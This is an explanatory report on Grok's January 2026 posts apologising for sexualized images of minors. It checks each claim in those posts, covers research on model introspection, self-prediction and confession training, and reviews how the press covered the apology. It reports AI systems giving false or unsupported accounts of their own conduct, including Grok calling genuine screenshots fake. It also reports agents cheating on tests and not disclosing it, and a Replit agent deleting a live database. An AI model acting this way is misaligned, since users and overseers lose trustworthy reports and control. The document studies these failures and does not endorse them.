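A chatbot in public use can get facts from its training data, its system prompt, the current conversation or a search. Training data ends before the model's release. Grok's would have included plenty about child-protection law and corporate apologies, but nothing about an image made on December 28, because a released model does not normally keep learning from its conversations.

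xAI's staff could have put news of a repair in the system prompt. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of Jane Doe, the South Carolina woman suing xAI, quotes parts of the published prompts. Those parts are rules about content and contain no such news.

The thread contains whatever users have written, true or false. A search can add public posts and web pages, although in July 2025 xAI told Grok to avoid searching when users asked about its behavior. If that instruction still applied in January, Grok had even less information.

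The model does not normally receive staff messages, engineers' change records, or logs of the account's millions of other conversations. A company could connect a chatbot to such records, but that would be strange for an account that answers anyone in public.

Each reply also comes from a new run of the program. The run that apologized had no memory of the run that produced the image four days earlier, so the "I" in "I deeply regret an incident" covers two runs that shared only the software and whatever was visible on X.

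### The claims one by one

| Claim in Grok's posts | Where Grok could have got it | What knowing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Grok made a sexualized image of two girls | The thread, the user's prompt or a search | Access to the public post |
| The image potentially broke US law | Training data | General legal knowledge |
| There was "a failure in safeguards" | Inference from the image and Grok's rules | The same, but xAI's records to say which safeguard failed |
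| "I've reviewed recent interactions" and found "isolated cases" | Examples in the thread or in search results | Logs of the account's output, and a count |
| "xAI is reviewing" | A guess, or a public remark by staff | Word from someone at xAI |
| "we've identified lapses" and "are urgently fixing them" | Inference for the lapses, a guess for the rest | Word from someone at xAI |

The claim about safeguards is the best supported. Grok had a rule against such images and had published one anyway, so some safeguard had failed. Any reader of X could have drawn the same conclusion, and Grok's statement did not identify which filter, instruction or piece of training had failed.

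"I've reviewed recent interactions" is much harder to believe, although it sounds the most like evidence. A search might have returned a handful of posts, but determining whether cases are isolated takes a count across the whole account.

Grok might have found one public statement to support its promises. On January 1 an xAI employee told a user that the team was "looking into" tighter guardrails. If Grok found that post in a search before Friday's reply, then "urgently fixing" exaggerated a real statement. The apology may be older than the employee's post, in which case its "xAI is reviewing" could not have been based on it.

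### How an accusation comes back as an admission

Grok's Friday post, "we've identified lapses in safeguards", roughly repeats the user's complaint and adds a promise to fix the lapses. Because Grok wrote it in the company's voice, it looks like confirmation from someone with inside knowledge.

A chatbot can apologize for something it never did if the prompt describes the offense. *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, criticizes people, including journalists, who ask a chatbot for an apology and treat the result as reflection on something it did. The post gives the example of a prompt that reminded ChatGPT of an invented conversation "last month" in which it had urged a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive. A chatbot that accepts such a premise can express regret for the invented event as readily as for a real one.

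A search can also return Grok's own earlier replies. By Friday its apology was all over X and in the news. A search could have returned the apology, or an article presenting it as xAI's admission, and "As noted" would then have referred to one of Grok's own earlier guesses. Whether that happened in January is unknown.

When X briefly suspended the @grok account in August 2025, Gizmodo seems to have reported Grok's guess about the reason as X's explanation. *Elon Musk Can't Control His AI* (Gizmodo, 2025) says X described the reason as "inappropriate posts", but the only statement in the article that contains those words is one of Grok's replies. *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (AFP, 2025) reported that there was no official explanation. If the phrase did come from Grok, anyone who asked about the suspension the next day could have been given Grok's guess with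 a news outlet cited as the source.

### Grok's earlier accounts of itself

The suspension lasted less than half an hour but produced many explanations. Grok told one user that xAI had removed the inappropriate posts and "implemented safeguards against hate speech", which is very close to Grok's wording in January 2026. It told others that X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. In one version, "pro-Israel users" had flagged it (Rizwan, 2025, *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?*). AFP also collected explanations that cited technical bugs and incorrect answers reported by users.

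Grok also denied that it had been suspended. Rizwan reports that it called a screenshot of the suspension notice "a fake". Al Bawaba's *Elon Musk Grok chatbot faces brief suspension drama on X* (2025) reports that Grok said the screenshots dated from an earlier glitch in July.

Some of these accounts included real facts. Grok told an AFP reporter that a July update had loosened its filters and that this had led to the trouble over Gaza. xAI had changed Grok's instructions that July, but nobody at the company had confirmed that the change led to the suspension. The true detail makes Grok's explanation more convincing than the evidence justifies.

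Less than five months before the apology, Musk, the head of xAI, called Grok's suspension from the company's sister platform "just a dumb error" and wrote publicly that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended." He had an interest in playing down the claim about Gaza, and "dumb error" explains very little. Still, his remark about what Grok knew fits both its contradictory answers and the way the system works.

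A month earlier, Grok had disowned one of its own posts. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (2025) reports that Grok answered a user's question about Musk's dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. When the post went viral, Grok wrote "Apologies for the slip". Almost a day later, the post disappeared from X, and Grok began telling users "The screenshot is fake". The newsletter had a screen recording of the original.

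Spitfire News worries that the owners of such a product could use it to rewrite history. They could, but Grok's two replies in this case probably followed from what it could see at the time. While the post was up, Grok could see it in the thread and apologized for it. After the post was deleted, all that remained was a user's claim that Grok had once posted as Elon Musk, which does sound like a hoax.

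xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" for Grok's "white genocide" replies of May 2025. When David Caswell, an AI expert, asked Grok who might have modified its system prompt, Grok named Musk as the "most likely" culprit, AFP reports. A model can read its system prompt, but the prompt doesn't include a record of who edited it. Musk had publicly promoted the same claim about South Africa, so anyone who followed the news might have suspected him. xAI's phrase doesn't identify anyone, so it neither confirms nor refutes Grok's answer. That answer was a guess, but some readers would have taken it as firsthand knowledge of events inside the company.

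Jane Doe's exchange with Grok took place during the same days as the January posts. On January 3, she found that Grok had turned a photograph of her, fully clothed, into a public picture of her in a revealing bikini. She reported it to X and complained to Grok. According to the *Class Action Complaint*, Grok denied making the picture or posting any images since January 1, and claimed that it could not generate or edit images at all. It still said it was sorry this was happening to her and called it "shitty" and "invasive".

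If her account is accurate, every denial was wrong about the @grok account, which was publishing images in enormous numbers that week. Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, warns that such responses from a chatbot are typically unreliable. The limits on what Grok had access to help explain the denials. It had no log of its other conversations, so it could not look up her picture. It may have denied editing because she used an interface that X provided for contacting Grok, and the software there may not have given the model any image tools. If so, the denial was correct for that chat window but not for the product as a whole.

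The apology did not depend on any of this, because her complaint contained all the information it required. Grok could apologize for the picture while denying that it had made it. She kept reporting the picture to X several times a day, and X took it down on the third day.

Other companies' systems make the same kind of mistake. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his live database. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent told him a rollback could not restore the data. He tried one anyway, and it worked. The agent had run the damaging command itself, so it had much more direct information than Grok had in January, but it was still wrong about what the system around it could do.

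### Can a model report on its own workings?

All of these failures concern facts outside the model. A defender of Grok's posts could argue that a model might still have some insight into its own processing, and so might know what had gone wrong even if it didn't know what xAI was doing about it. Researchers have tested whether models have such insight and found that they do to a limited extent, though there is considerable dispute about what this finding means.

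The best-known tests come from Anthropic, which first published them in 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations (the numbers that pass between a model's layers while it handles text) that go with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtracted those for ordinary text. He added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected "thought". Because he knew what he had injected, he could check the model's answer against it.

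A trial counted as a success only if the model named the injected concept and reported noticing the injection before it had written the word, so that it could not have inferred the injection from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best setting. The released Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials with nothing injected, so the successes were not just a habit of answering yes.

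The prompt in these trials had explained that injections might occur. When Lindsey instead asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", two of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. He writes that failures "remain the norm" and that the models often add unverifiable details about their experience. His test also covers a single run of the model, with the altered activations present while it answers. Grok's apology was about an earlier run, whose activations no longer existed.

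One of his criteria is that a self-report must be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that the report would have changed if the state it describes had been different. A model's statement that it is a language model is accurate but ungrounded if the model makes it because its developer trained it to. By that standard, the statement "xAI is reviewing" in the January posts could have been true and still ungrounded.

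Later studies have narrowed the positive result. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on large open models and found that the models could often detect that something had happened but not identify what. They then made up an answer, favoring common, concrete words such as "apple".

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether the models were detecting injections at all. They added trials that left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, two open models that had passed the original test, often labeled these trials as injected thoughts too. Even when "manipulated text" was one of the possible answers, they could not reliably tell the prompts from the injections. The models may therefore have been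 reacting to anything odd. Singh and colleagues could not run this control on Anthropic's Claude. They conclude that passing the original test doesn't establish introspection, not that models lack it.

Some of these tasks may also be easier than they look. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed a model nine sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them and asked it which one. The fully trained model answered correctly 89.6% of the time when the disturbance came at the first layer, but only 37.7% when it came six layers later. A simple classifier could identify the disturbed sentence better than chance even in an untrained network with random weights. So the information is easy to extract, and a model that reports it need not have any wider access to its own computation.

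Grok's posts, though, mostly described behavior, such as what it generates and what its safeguards block. The most relevant study here is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which measured how models behaved in nine kinds of test, including tests of lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Blandfort and Pawar then asked the models to predict their own rates in different situations and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation.

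| Who predicted the model's behavior, and from what | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |

A model's account of itself predicted its behavior no better than its account of AI assistants in general did, and other models' accounts of themselves predicted it slightly better. Asking about "you" clearly made the answers more flattering. Models put their own rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic AI agent. The newer and larger models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, did not give detectably more accurate accounts of themselves, although the data could not rule out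 a small improvement.

That would explain rather well Friday's statement, "I don't generate any images of children in bikinis", which fairly describes how an AI assistant is supposed to behave but wasn't true of Grok that week.

Training can make a model's reports about itself more accurate. In work summarized by the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behavior. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that a model trained for long enough on a set of choices could accurately report the preferences it had learned, although nobody had trained it to report them. They describe their setting as restricted. Blandfort and Pawar also tried training a model on its own record,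 but the training changed its behavior, so the model ended up partly describing how it used to behave.

Even a model with perfect insight into its own processing would have had trouble explaining the December image. xAI's image model and its filters are separate software from the language model that writes Grok's replies, so Grok could not examine them by introspection.

### Training a model to confess

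A month before Grok's apology, OpenAI published *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), which describes a method for getting models to admit their failures. A confession is a second output that the model writes after its answer, when a system message requests one. It lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer did, and notes any uncertainties.

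During training, a grader rewards the main answer for being correct, helpful, safe and so on, but rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting to a shortcut therefore doesn't reduce the model's reward for the main answer, and it increases the reward for the confession.

OpenAI gives the example of a request for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the letter and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

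OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran it through tests designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As worded, that is a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed could be higher. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, if a model broke instructions in 400 and failed to confess in 44 of those, the rate would be 4.4% of answers but 11% of violations. OpenAI reports that most failures to confess came from confusion, such as when the model did not recognize its mistake. It calls the work a limited-scale proof of concept.

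Without such training, models are less forthcoming about what they have just done. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which AI agents cheated on a task where the test conflicted with the written specification. In 97% of them, the agent recognized the conflict in its reasoning. Only 259 of the reports to the user, a little over half, disclosed the conflict even partly, and the rate varied widely between models.

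A chatbot asked to confess can also admit to faults it doesn't have. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes how researchers planted bad habits in models and then asked the models to confess. A control model with no such habit also confessed, claiming specific, sinister-sounding goals about maximizing engagement and collecting data. The question largely determined the details.

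OpenAI's method works, to the extent that it does, because the confession is about an answer the model has just given. The instructions and the answer are both in the model's context, and a grader can compare the confession with them. Grok could in principle have produced a similar confession on December 28 if it had been asked in a system message, immediately after making the image, whether the output broke the rule against sexualized images of minors. An honest yes would have been useful.

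"xAI is reviewing" is a different kind of claim because it concerns what people at a company are doing, and Grok's text probably contained nothing to compare it with. Training for honesty might have led Grok to write that it did not know. To write truthfully that a review was under way, Grok would have needed someone at xAI to tell it, and one line in the system prompt would have been enough.

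## Did the fix that Grok announced take place?

xAI did restrict Grok's images, but the first technical blocks came on January 8, six days after Grok wrote that "we" were "urgently fixing" the lapses. The restrictions worked better on the public @grok account than in Grok's app and website. Grok's other much-quoted claim, that it had found "isolated cases", was wrong on the day it appeared.

### "Isolated cases"

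On January 1, Grok described "isolated cases" of "AI images depicting minors in minimal clothing". The AI Forensics sample is the fairest check on this because it ends on the same day. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that the @grok account had posted since December 25, without filtering them by content. A Google vision model then described each image, and 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis.

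The sample's best-known figure is that 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but that includes people in any kind of clothing. Bouchaud checked those images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. This count, about one in 670 of all the images in the sample, comes closest to what Grok had described.

Conger and colleagues count 311,762 images made by Grok in the nine days before the surge of December 31. At Bouchaud's rate of one in 670, about 470 of those would have shown someone who looked 18 or younger in minimal clothing. The estimate is rough, because Bouchaud does not present the collection as a random sample and its dates only partly match those nine days. Still, hundreds of such images in nine days would be a pattern, and even the 30 that Bouchaud saw are hard to call isolated.

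The two larger counts come from Conger and colleagues at The New York Times and from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. Both mostly cover the days after Grok's reply, when its image output had grown about fourteenfold.

| Who counted | Images examined | When Grok posted them | What they counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | December 25 to January 1 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% | None given |
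| Bouchaud | The same | The same | Girls and young women in minimal attire who looked 18 or younger | 0.15% (30 images) | None given |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of anyone | 65% (12,995 images) | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
| CCDH | The same | The same | Sexualized images that appeared to show children | 0.5% (101 images) | About 23,300 |

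Conger and colleagues took their total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by eye. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), CCDH used AI assistance to classify a random sample of the 4.6 million images. It then scaled up the results. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the scaled-up figures.

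The two estimates differ by 1.2 million images, and CCDH's two extra days explain little of that. Applying CCDH's 65% share of sexualized images to the Times's total would still give 2.9 million. A bigger reason is that the Times counted only women. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire were women. If the same was true of CCDH's sexualized images, sexualized images of women made up about 53% of all Grok's images, which explains roughly half the gap between CCDH's 65% and the Times's 41%. Different definitions probably account for the rest. The Times aimed for a conservative estimate, whereas CCDH included anyone in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, so some of its images may have been fairly ordinary beach pictures.

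The figure for children is based on 101 images. Allowing only for sampling error, the true total would be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Mistakes about age could matter more, since a model had to guess the age of people in altered or invented pictures. CCDH is also not a neutral observer. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on X, and a court dismissed the case. The Times's separate count supports CCDH's estimate of the overall scale, but not its figure for children.

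### "Urgently fixing"

Grok kept producing sexualized images after its January 2 post. In ten minutes that day, Reuters reporters saw 102 requests to put people in bikinis. Grok fully complied with at least 21, according to Aaj TV's version of their story, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos*.

A few days later, the researcher Genevieve Oh examined 24 hours of the account's images and found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying," according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* reports that Oh found 85% of Grok's images were sexualized. If both figures come from the same count, Oh saw about 7,900 images an hour in all. The Times's total averages about 20,000 an hour, so Oh probably captured only part of the output.

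The companies may nevertheless have been doing some work internally. X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had started its crisis protocol on December 28 and begun working with xAI. Both companies said they had immediately run "sweeps" to find images that broke their rules, and more in early January. If that is right, "xAI is reviewing" was accurate, and "urgently fixing" may have been too.

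This account warrants caution. Sweeps can remove images after Grok has published them, but they don't stop it from making more. Bouchaud, whose data run to January 2, found that most of the content was still on X. Most of the evidence for the protocol also comes from the companies themselves. X Corp. added it to its privacy assessment only in March 2026, without explaining what it involved. The company claimed there that the December incident had shown the protocol to be effective, but the Commissioner disagreed.

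xAI introduced the first technical measures on January 8. It limited image generation through the @grok account to paying users, and it told the Commissioner that it also blocked the account from making sexualized images of identifiable people. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. xAI told the Commissioner that it extended its block to Grok's app and website, and to the chat window inside X, the same day. The Commissioner noted that the companies had taken "over ten days" from the start of the crisis protocol to introduce technical measures, and called the response untimely.

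"Lapses" was also a generous word, because it suggests that the safeguards normally worked. AI Forensics' policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) says that users did not have to circumvent anything and that simple, direct requests worked. This conflicts with the companies' explanation that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards. Some users may well have done so, but AI Forensics' evidence suggests that many did not need to.

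### How well the restrictions worked

The restrictions had a clear effect on Grok's public account. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by January 13 and 14. Conger and colleagues report that restricting images to paying users also greatly reduced their number. They add that after the January 14 announcement, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

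Part of the fall may have come from a change in who was requesting images, rather than from better filters. Verified users had made 22% of the images before the limit and nearly all of them afterwards. AI Forensics objected that X had "monetized the restriction" instead of removing the capability.

Results were much worse in the versions of Grok that answer in private. AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 conversations on January 19 and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). Users had presumably chosen to share these conversations by link, since outsiders cannot see the others. The sample is therefore weak evidence of how people typically use Grok, but AI Forensics concluded from it that Grok could still make such images.

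Reuters ran a more controlled test. Nine of its reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, telling it that the people shown had not consented. The Reuters article *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* gives the results.

From January 14 to 16, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. On January 27 and 28, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests.

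The share of requests Grok fulfilled fell from 82% to 67%, but Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. With so few requests, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The reporters also tried the same or nearly the same prompts on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which refused them all, so refusing was technically possible.

These results are hard to reconcile with what xAI told the Commissioner about January 14. If the company did extend its block to every version of Grok that day, the block failed most of the time when Reuters tested it. However, the reporters used pictures of adults and did not ask for full nudity. Their test therefore can't show whether Grok had stopped making the kind of image it had apologized for, which reporters could hardly have tested lawfully.

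### From March to the end of 2026

In March, X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner pointed out that X Corp. had not made clear what total it had halved. xAI gave no figures for the app and website. That month, xAI stopped non-paying users from making images in Imagine, the image section of the app and website, and capped how much they could make in the chat section.

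xAI later told the Commissioner that it had improved its detection of images of minors and of requests to alter clothing. In its June report, the Commissioner welcomed the new safeguards but found that the companies had not shown that they worked. It had recommended suspending Grok's image tool until they did, and the companies had refused.

The day after that report came out, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit generated content still on Grok's platform. Some of the images could have been made before the restrictions, so hosting them is a different failure from generating new ones.

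A stricter version of the fix applies in Minnesota, where state law has, since August 1, banned companies from offering tools that "nudify" people. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers realistic images that show an intimate part of an identifiable person's body not shown in the original image. Penalties can reach $500,000 per violation.

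xAI is challenging the law in court, but it says it has disabled nudification for users in Minnesota. It also reported a rise of more than 10% in its moderation of image-editing prompts from the state, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. On September 4, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed the same day.

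xAI's own rules already banned nudifying real people everywhere. If its safeguards had fully enforced those rules, there should have been little left to disable in one state. xAI argues that the law also reaches some consensual images, which could account for part of the change. Either way, the state's lawyers note that xAI's own declaration describes the technology as a feature that the company can deactivate selectively. By August, then, xAI could switch off this capability for a whole state when the law required it.

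Nobody has yet settled whether the safeguards are adequate elsewhere. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's AI companies in November, alleging that they had misled consumers about the safeguards. Both cases are unresolved (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

### The verdict on each claim

In this table, "unsupported" means that Grok had no known grounds for the claim when it posted it, whatever came out later.

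| Grok's claim | Posted | Verdict at the time | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was "a failure in safeguards" | December 31 or January 1 | True | The Commissioner found the safeguards insufficient |
| "xAI is reviewing" | December 31 or January 1 | Unsupported | The companies say they began investigating on December 28 |
| The images of minors were "isolated cases" | January 1 | False | Bouchaud found 30 in a sample of 20,000 images |
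| "improvements are ongoing to block such requests entirely" | January 1 | Unsupported | Technical blocks began on January 8, but the companies have not shown that they work fully |
| "we've identified lapses" | January 2 | True that there were lapses, unsupported that xAI had identified them | The companies say they were already investigating |
| "urgently fixing them" | January 2 | Unsupported | The first technical blocks came six days later |
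| "I don't generate any images of children in bikinis" | January 2 | False | Most of the 30 images that Bouchaud found showed bikinis or transparent clothes |
| "My safeguards block such generations" | January 2 | False | CCDH found 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children in a sample running to January 8 |

Grok's claims about xAI's work are unsupported, but they could be true. Engineers often need several days to build and test a change, so someone at xAI may already have been working on the January 8 blocks when Grok posted on January 2.

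But those blocks don't show that Grok's announcement was based on information about them. Suppose, to invent a figure, that eight in ten companies facing an outcry like this one change their product within two weeks. A chatbot that always promised a fix would be right in eight cases out of ten without any information about the companies. In the other two, users would wait for a fix that never came.

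## How was it reported, and what should reporters have written?

Many early stories quoted Grok as if it were a company spokesperson, and a few attributed its words to xAI itself. Critics were right that "Grok apologizes" misled readers, because a user had requested the apology. They need a different argument against the headlines about "lapses in safeguards", since nobody is known to have asked for that admission. In both cases, reporters could have avoided most of the problem by mentioning the user's prompt and xAI's silence.

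### Who seemed to be speaking

Reporters worked from the same few posts but attributed them differently. The table compares eight stories from the first days of January, including DW's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Faces Criticism After Grok Chatbox is Used*.

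| Story | Wording | Who seems to be speaking | What readers learned about the user's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and Sriram | "Grok says" | Grok | One post was a reply to a user, but not what the user had asked |
| CBS News | "acknowledged", "admission" | Grok | Friday's post answered "one person", but nothing about the request for an apology |
| Fatimah | "is searching for solutions" | Nobody, since the story states it as fact | Nothing |
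| The Hill | "apologizes" | Grok | The apology came "after a user asked" |
| Gizmodo | "issued an apology upon request" | Grok | Someone had requested the apology |
| Bloomberg Law | "generated a post" | Grok, as a program | The post was a response |
| The Daily Beast | "X Admits" (headline) | X | Users had prompted both the apology and the "isolated cases" reply |
| IBTimes UK | "The people behind the chatbox" issued an apology | Staff at xAI | Nothing in the opening |

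A reporter who writes that Grok "said" there were lapses claims only that the words appeared. "Acknowledged" and "admission" also imply, correctly, that the lapses were real, but they wrongly suggest that Grok had the authority to admit them for xAI.

Fatimah went further by reporting, without attribution, that "Elon Musk's Grok is searching for solutions." This was wrong about how the account works. Grok wrote a reply when a user tagged it and did nothing about the problem between replies.

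Some paraphrases also changed the claim. Grok had written that "we" were urgently fixing the lapses, which, if it meant anything, meant xAI's engineers. CNBC, as Molloy quotes it in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, reported that Grok said "it" was urgently fixing the issue. CBS News made the same change, reporting that Grok was fixing the holes in its own system. Both versions described a chatbot repairing itself, which Grok had not claimed to be doing and could not do.

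The most damaging errors involved the company. Nobody behind the chatbot had apologized, but IBTimes UK reported that they had. It also reported that Musk had "stayed mum". The Daily Beast's headline attributed an admission to X, a different company from Grok's developer, even though its story ended by noting that X had not responded to a request for comment. The body of the story was otherwise among the more careful ones because it disclosed the prompts, but anyone who saw only the headline got the opposite impression.

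An Associated Press story carried by Fortune shows that reporters did not need to use Grok's words in place of a statement from xAI. Under the heading "Musk response", it gave two responses from the companies themselves, an xAI email that it presented as automated and the post from X's safety account.

### Reuters' two versions

Reuters replaced much of its story. The first version, by Mishra and Sriram, had a headline that began "Grok says" and blamed the images on lapses in safeguards. In the copy on the site of Pakistan's Express Tribune, every quotation comes from Grok. The quotations are followed by "Grok gave no further details," which reporters usually write when a spokesperson stops answering. Grok would have given more details to anyone who tagged it, though these might have been false.

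Reuters' new version, *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), quotes none of Grok's posts about safeguards. It opens with Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, who found that users were asking Grok to undress her in a photograph she had posted on New Year's Eve. She assumed Grok would refuse, but it complied. Reporters also counted requests and interviewed three experts, who said xAI had ignored warnings. One, Tyler Johnston of the AI watchdog The Midas Project, said the group had warned in August that xAI's image generator was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized".

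This version told readers much more about decisions at the company. Some of the improvement probably came from having more time. But the story also shows that Reuters lost nothing important by leaving out Grok's account of the safeguards.

The rewrite introduced a new problem by presenting "Legacy Media Lies" as xAI's "earlier statement" about reports of sexualized images of children, without mentioning that the message was automatic.

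Techdirt credits Reuters with changing the headline but notes that the old wording remained in the story's web address. The copy of the new version on the Malaysian site The Star has no note about the change, so readers of the first version would not learn why Grok's statements had been removed.

A news agency also cannot easily recall what it has sent out. The Express Tribune's page still had the old headline on March 31. Its short version doesn't mention any attempt to reach xAI, but the one in Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, goes on to describe Reuters' email asking for comment. Editors generally shorten agency stories by cutting from the end, so a last paragraph saying that the company didn't respond is easily lost, while the chatbot's assurances at the top stay in.

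### How Grok's words became xAI's

The misattribution spread to people who commented on the news. Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, who works on this kind of abuse, objected to the word "isolated" and attributed it to xAI, although it came from a reply generated by Grok. CBS News did not correct him. He may have read Grok's post himself or heard about it from a reporter.

It also reached a public database of news about harm from AI, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. The entry, *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors*, lists many articles, each with a note on why the event counts as an AI incident. The entry labels its summary and main explanation as AI-generated and includes a warning not to report its contents as the OECD's official views.

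At least five of the notes attribute Grok's words to the company. The note on a Business Insider article refers to "the company's acknowledgment of lapses in safeguards", and the one on a Portuguese article to "the company's admission of failures in safeguards". Another attributes the acknowledgment to "the system itself and its creators". No one with authority at xAI had publicly acknowledged any such lapses when those articles came out.

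Some of the listed headlines made the mistake easy to make. Several in Portuguese and Spanish described Grok as admitting or recognizing failures. The Brazilian business newspaper Valor Econômico attributed the statement to xAI instead of Grok, reporting that Musk's company "says" safeguard failures had led to the images. The software behind the OECD notes may have copied such wording from articles or made the same inference itself.

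The error didn't affect the classification, because Grok had made the images and they caused harm whether or not anyone admitted it. It matters more for anyone who uses the entry to learn how xAI behaved. A researcher comparing how companies respond to incidents could count xAI among those that promptly acknowledged a fault, when xAI was sending out "Legacy Media Lies" from its press address.

### The case against the headlines

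Molloy and Techdirt made much the same argument within days of the apology. It has five steps:

1. Grok wrote the text because a user prompted it.
2. Nobody at xAI had identified a fault or promised to repair it.
3. Headlines such as "Grok apologizes" and "Grok says" left readers with the impression that someone at xAI had.
4. Those readers therefore held a false belief.
5. With an apology apparently on the record, Musk and other executives came under less pressure to answer for the product.

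Both critics add that Grok cannot apologize or admit anything because it has no awareness of what happened. The newsletter User Mag agrees, and notes that some of Grok's replies expressed remorse while many others defended its earlier output.

The argument about the headlines doesn't depend on that claim about Grok's mind. Even if Grok were fully conscious and truly sorry, it would still have been speaking for itself at a user's request, and xAI would still have said nothing. Someone who thinks Molloy is too confident about what chatbots lack can therefore accept all five steps.

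Step 4 combines two beliefs a reader might form. The first, that xAI had publicly admitted a fault, was false. The second is that someone at xAI knew of the fault and was working on it. Molloy treats this as false too, but xAI and X Corp. later told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they had begun investigating on December 28. If that is true, readers were right about the investigation but had been given no good evidence for it.

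That second belief could still do harm, because a woman who read on January 2 that the fault was being urgently fixed might have waited to take down her photographs. Techdirt cites Wired's count from the following Tuesday, when Grok published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes.

### What can be said for "Grok said"

Reporters had a reasonable case for quoting the posts. xAI runs the account and had used it the previous July for its own statement. The public was already reading the apology, which would have been no less confusing if reporters had ignored it. It was also newsworthy that xAI left up posts from its own chatbot about possible crimes involving images the chatbot had generated.

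"Grok said" is also accurate, since the words appeared under Grok's name. Journalists routinely write "the report said" and "the statement said", and nobody concludes that documents have minds. On this view, critics were objecting to a harmless convention.

Grok did post the apology, which justifies covering it but not leaving out the request that produced it. If literal accuracy were enough, a reporter who found the other letter could have written "Grok refuses to apologize" just as accurately from the same day's evidence. Readers needed to know that users had asked for both. The Hill mentioned the request for the apology with the phrase "after a user asked for an apology", though its headline still read as though Grok had apologized unprompted.

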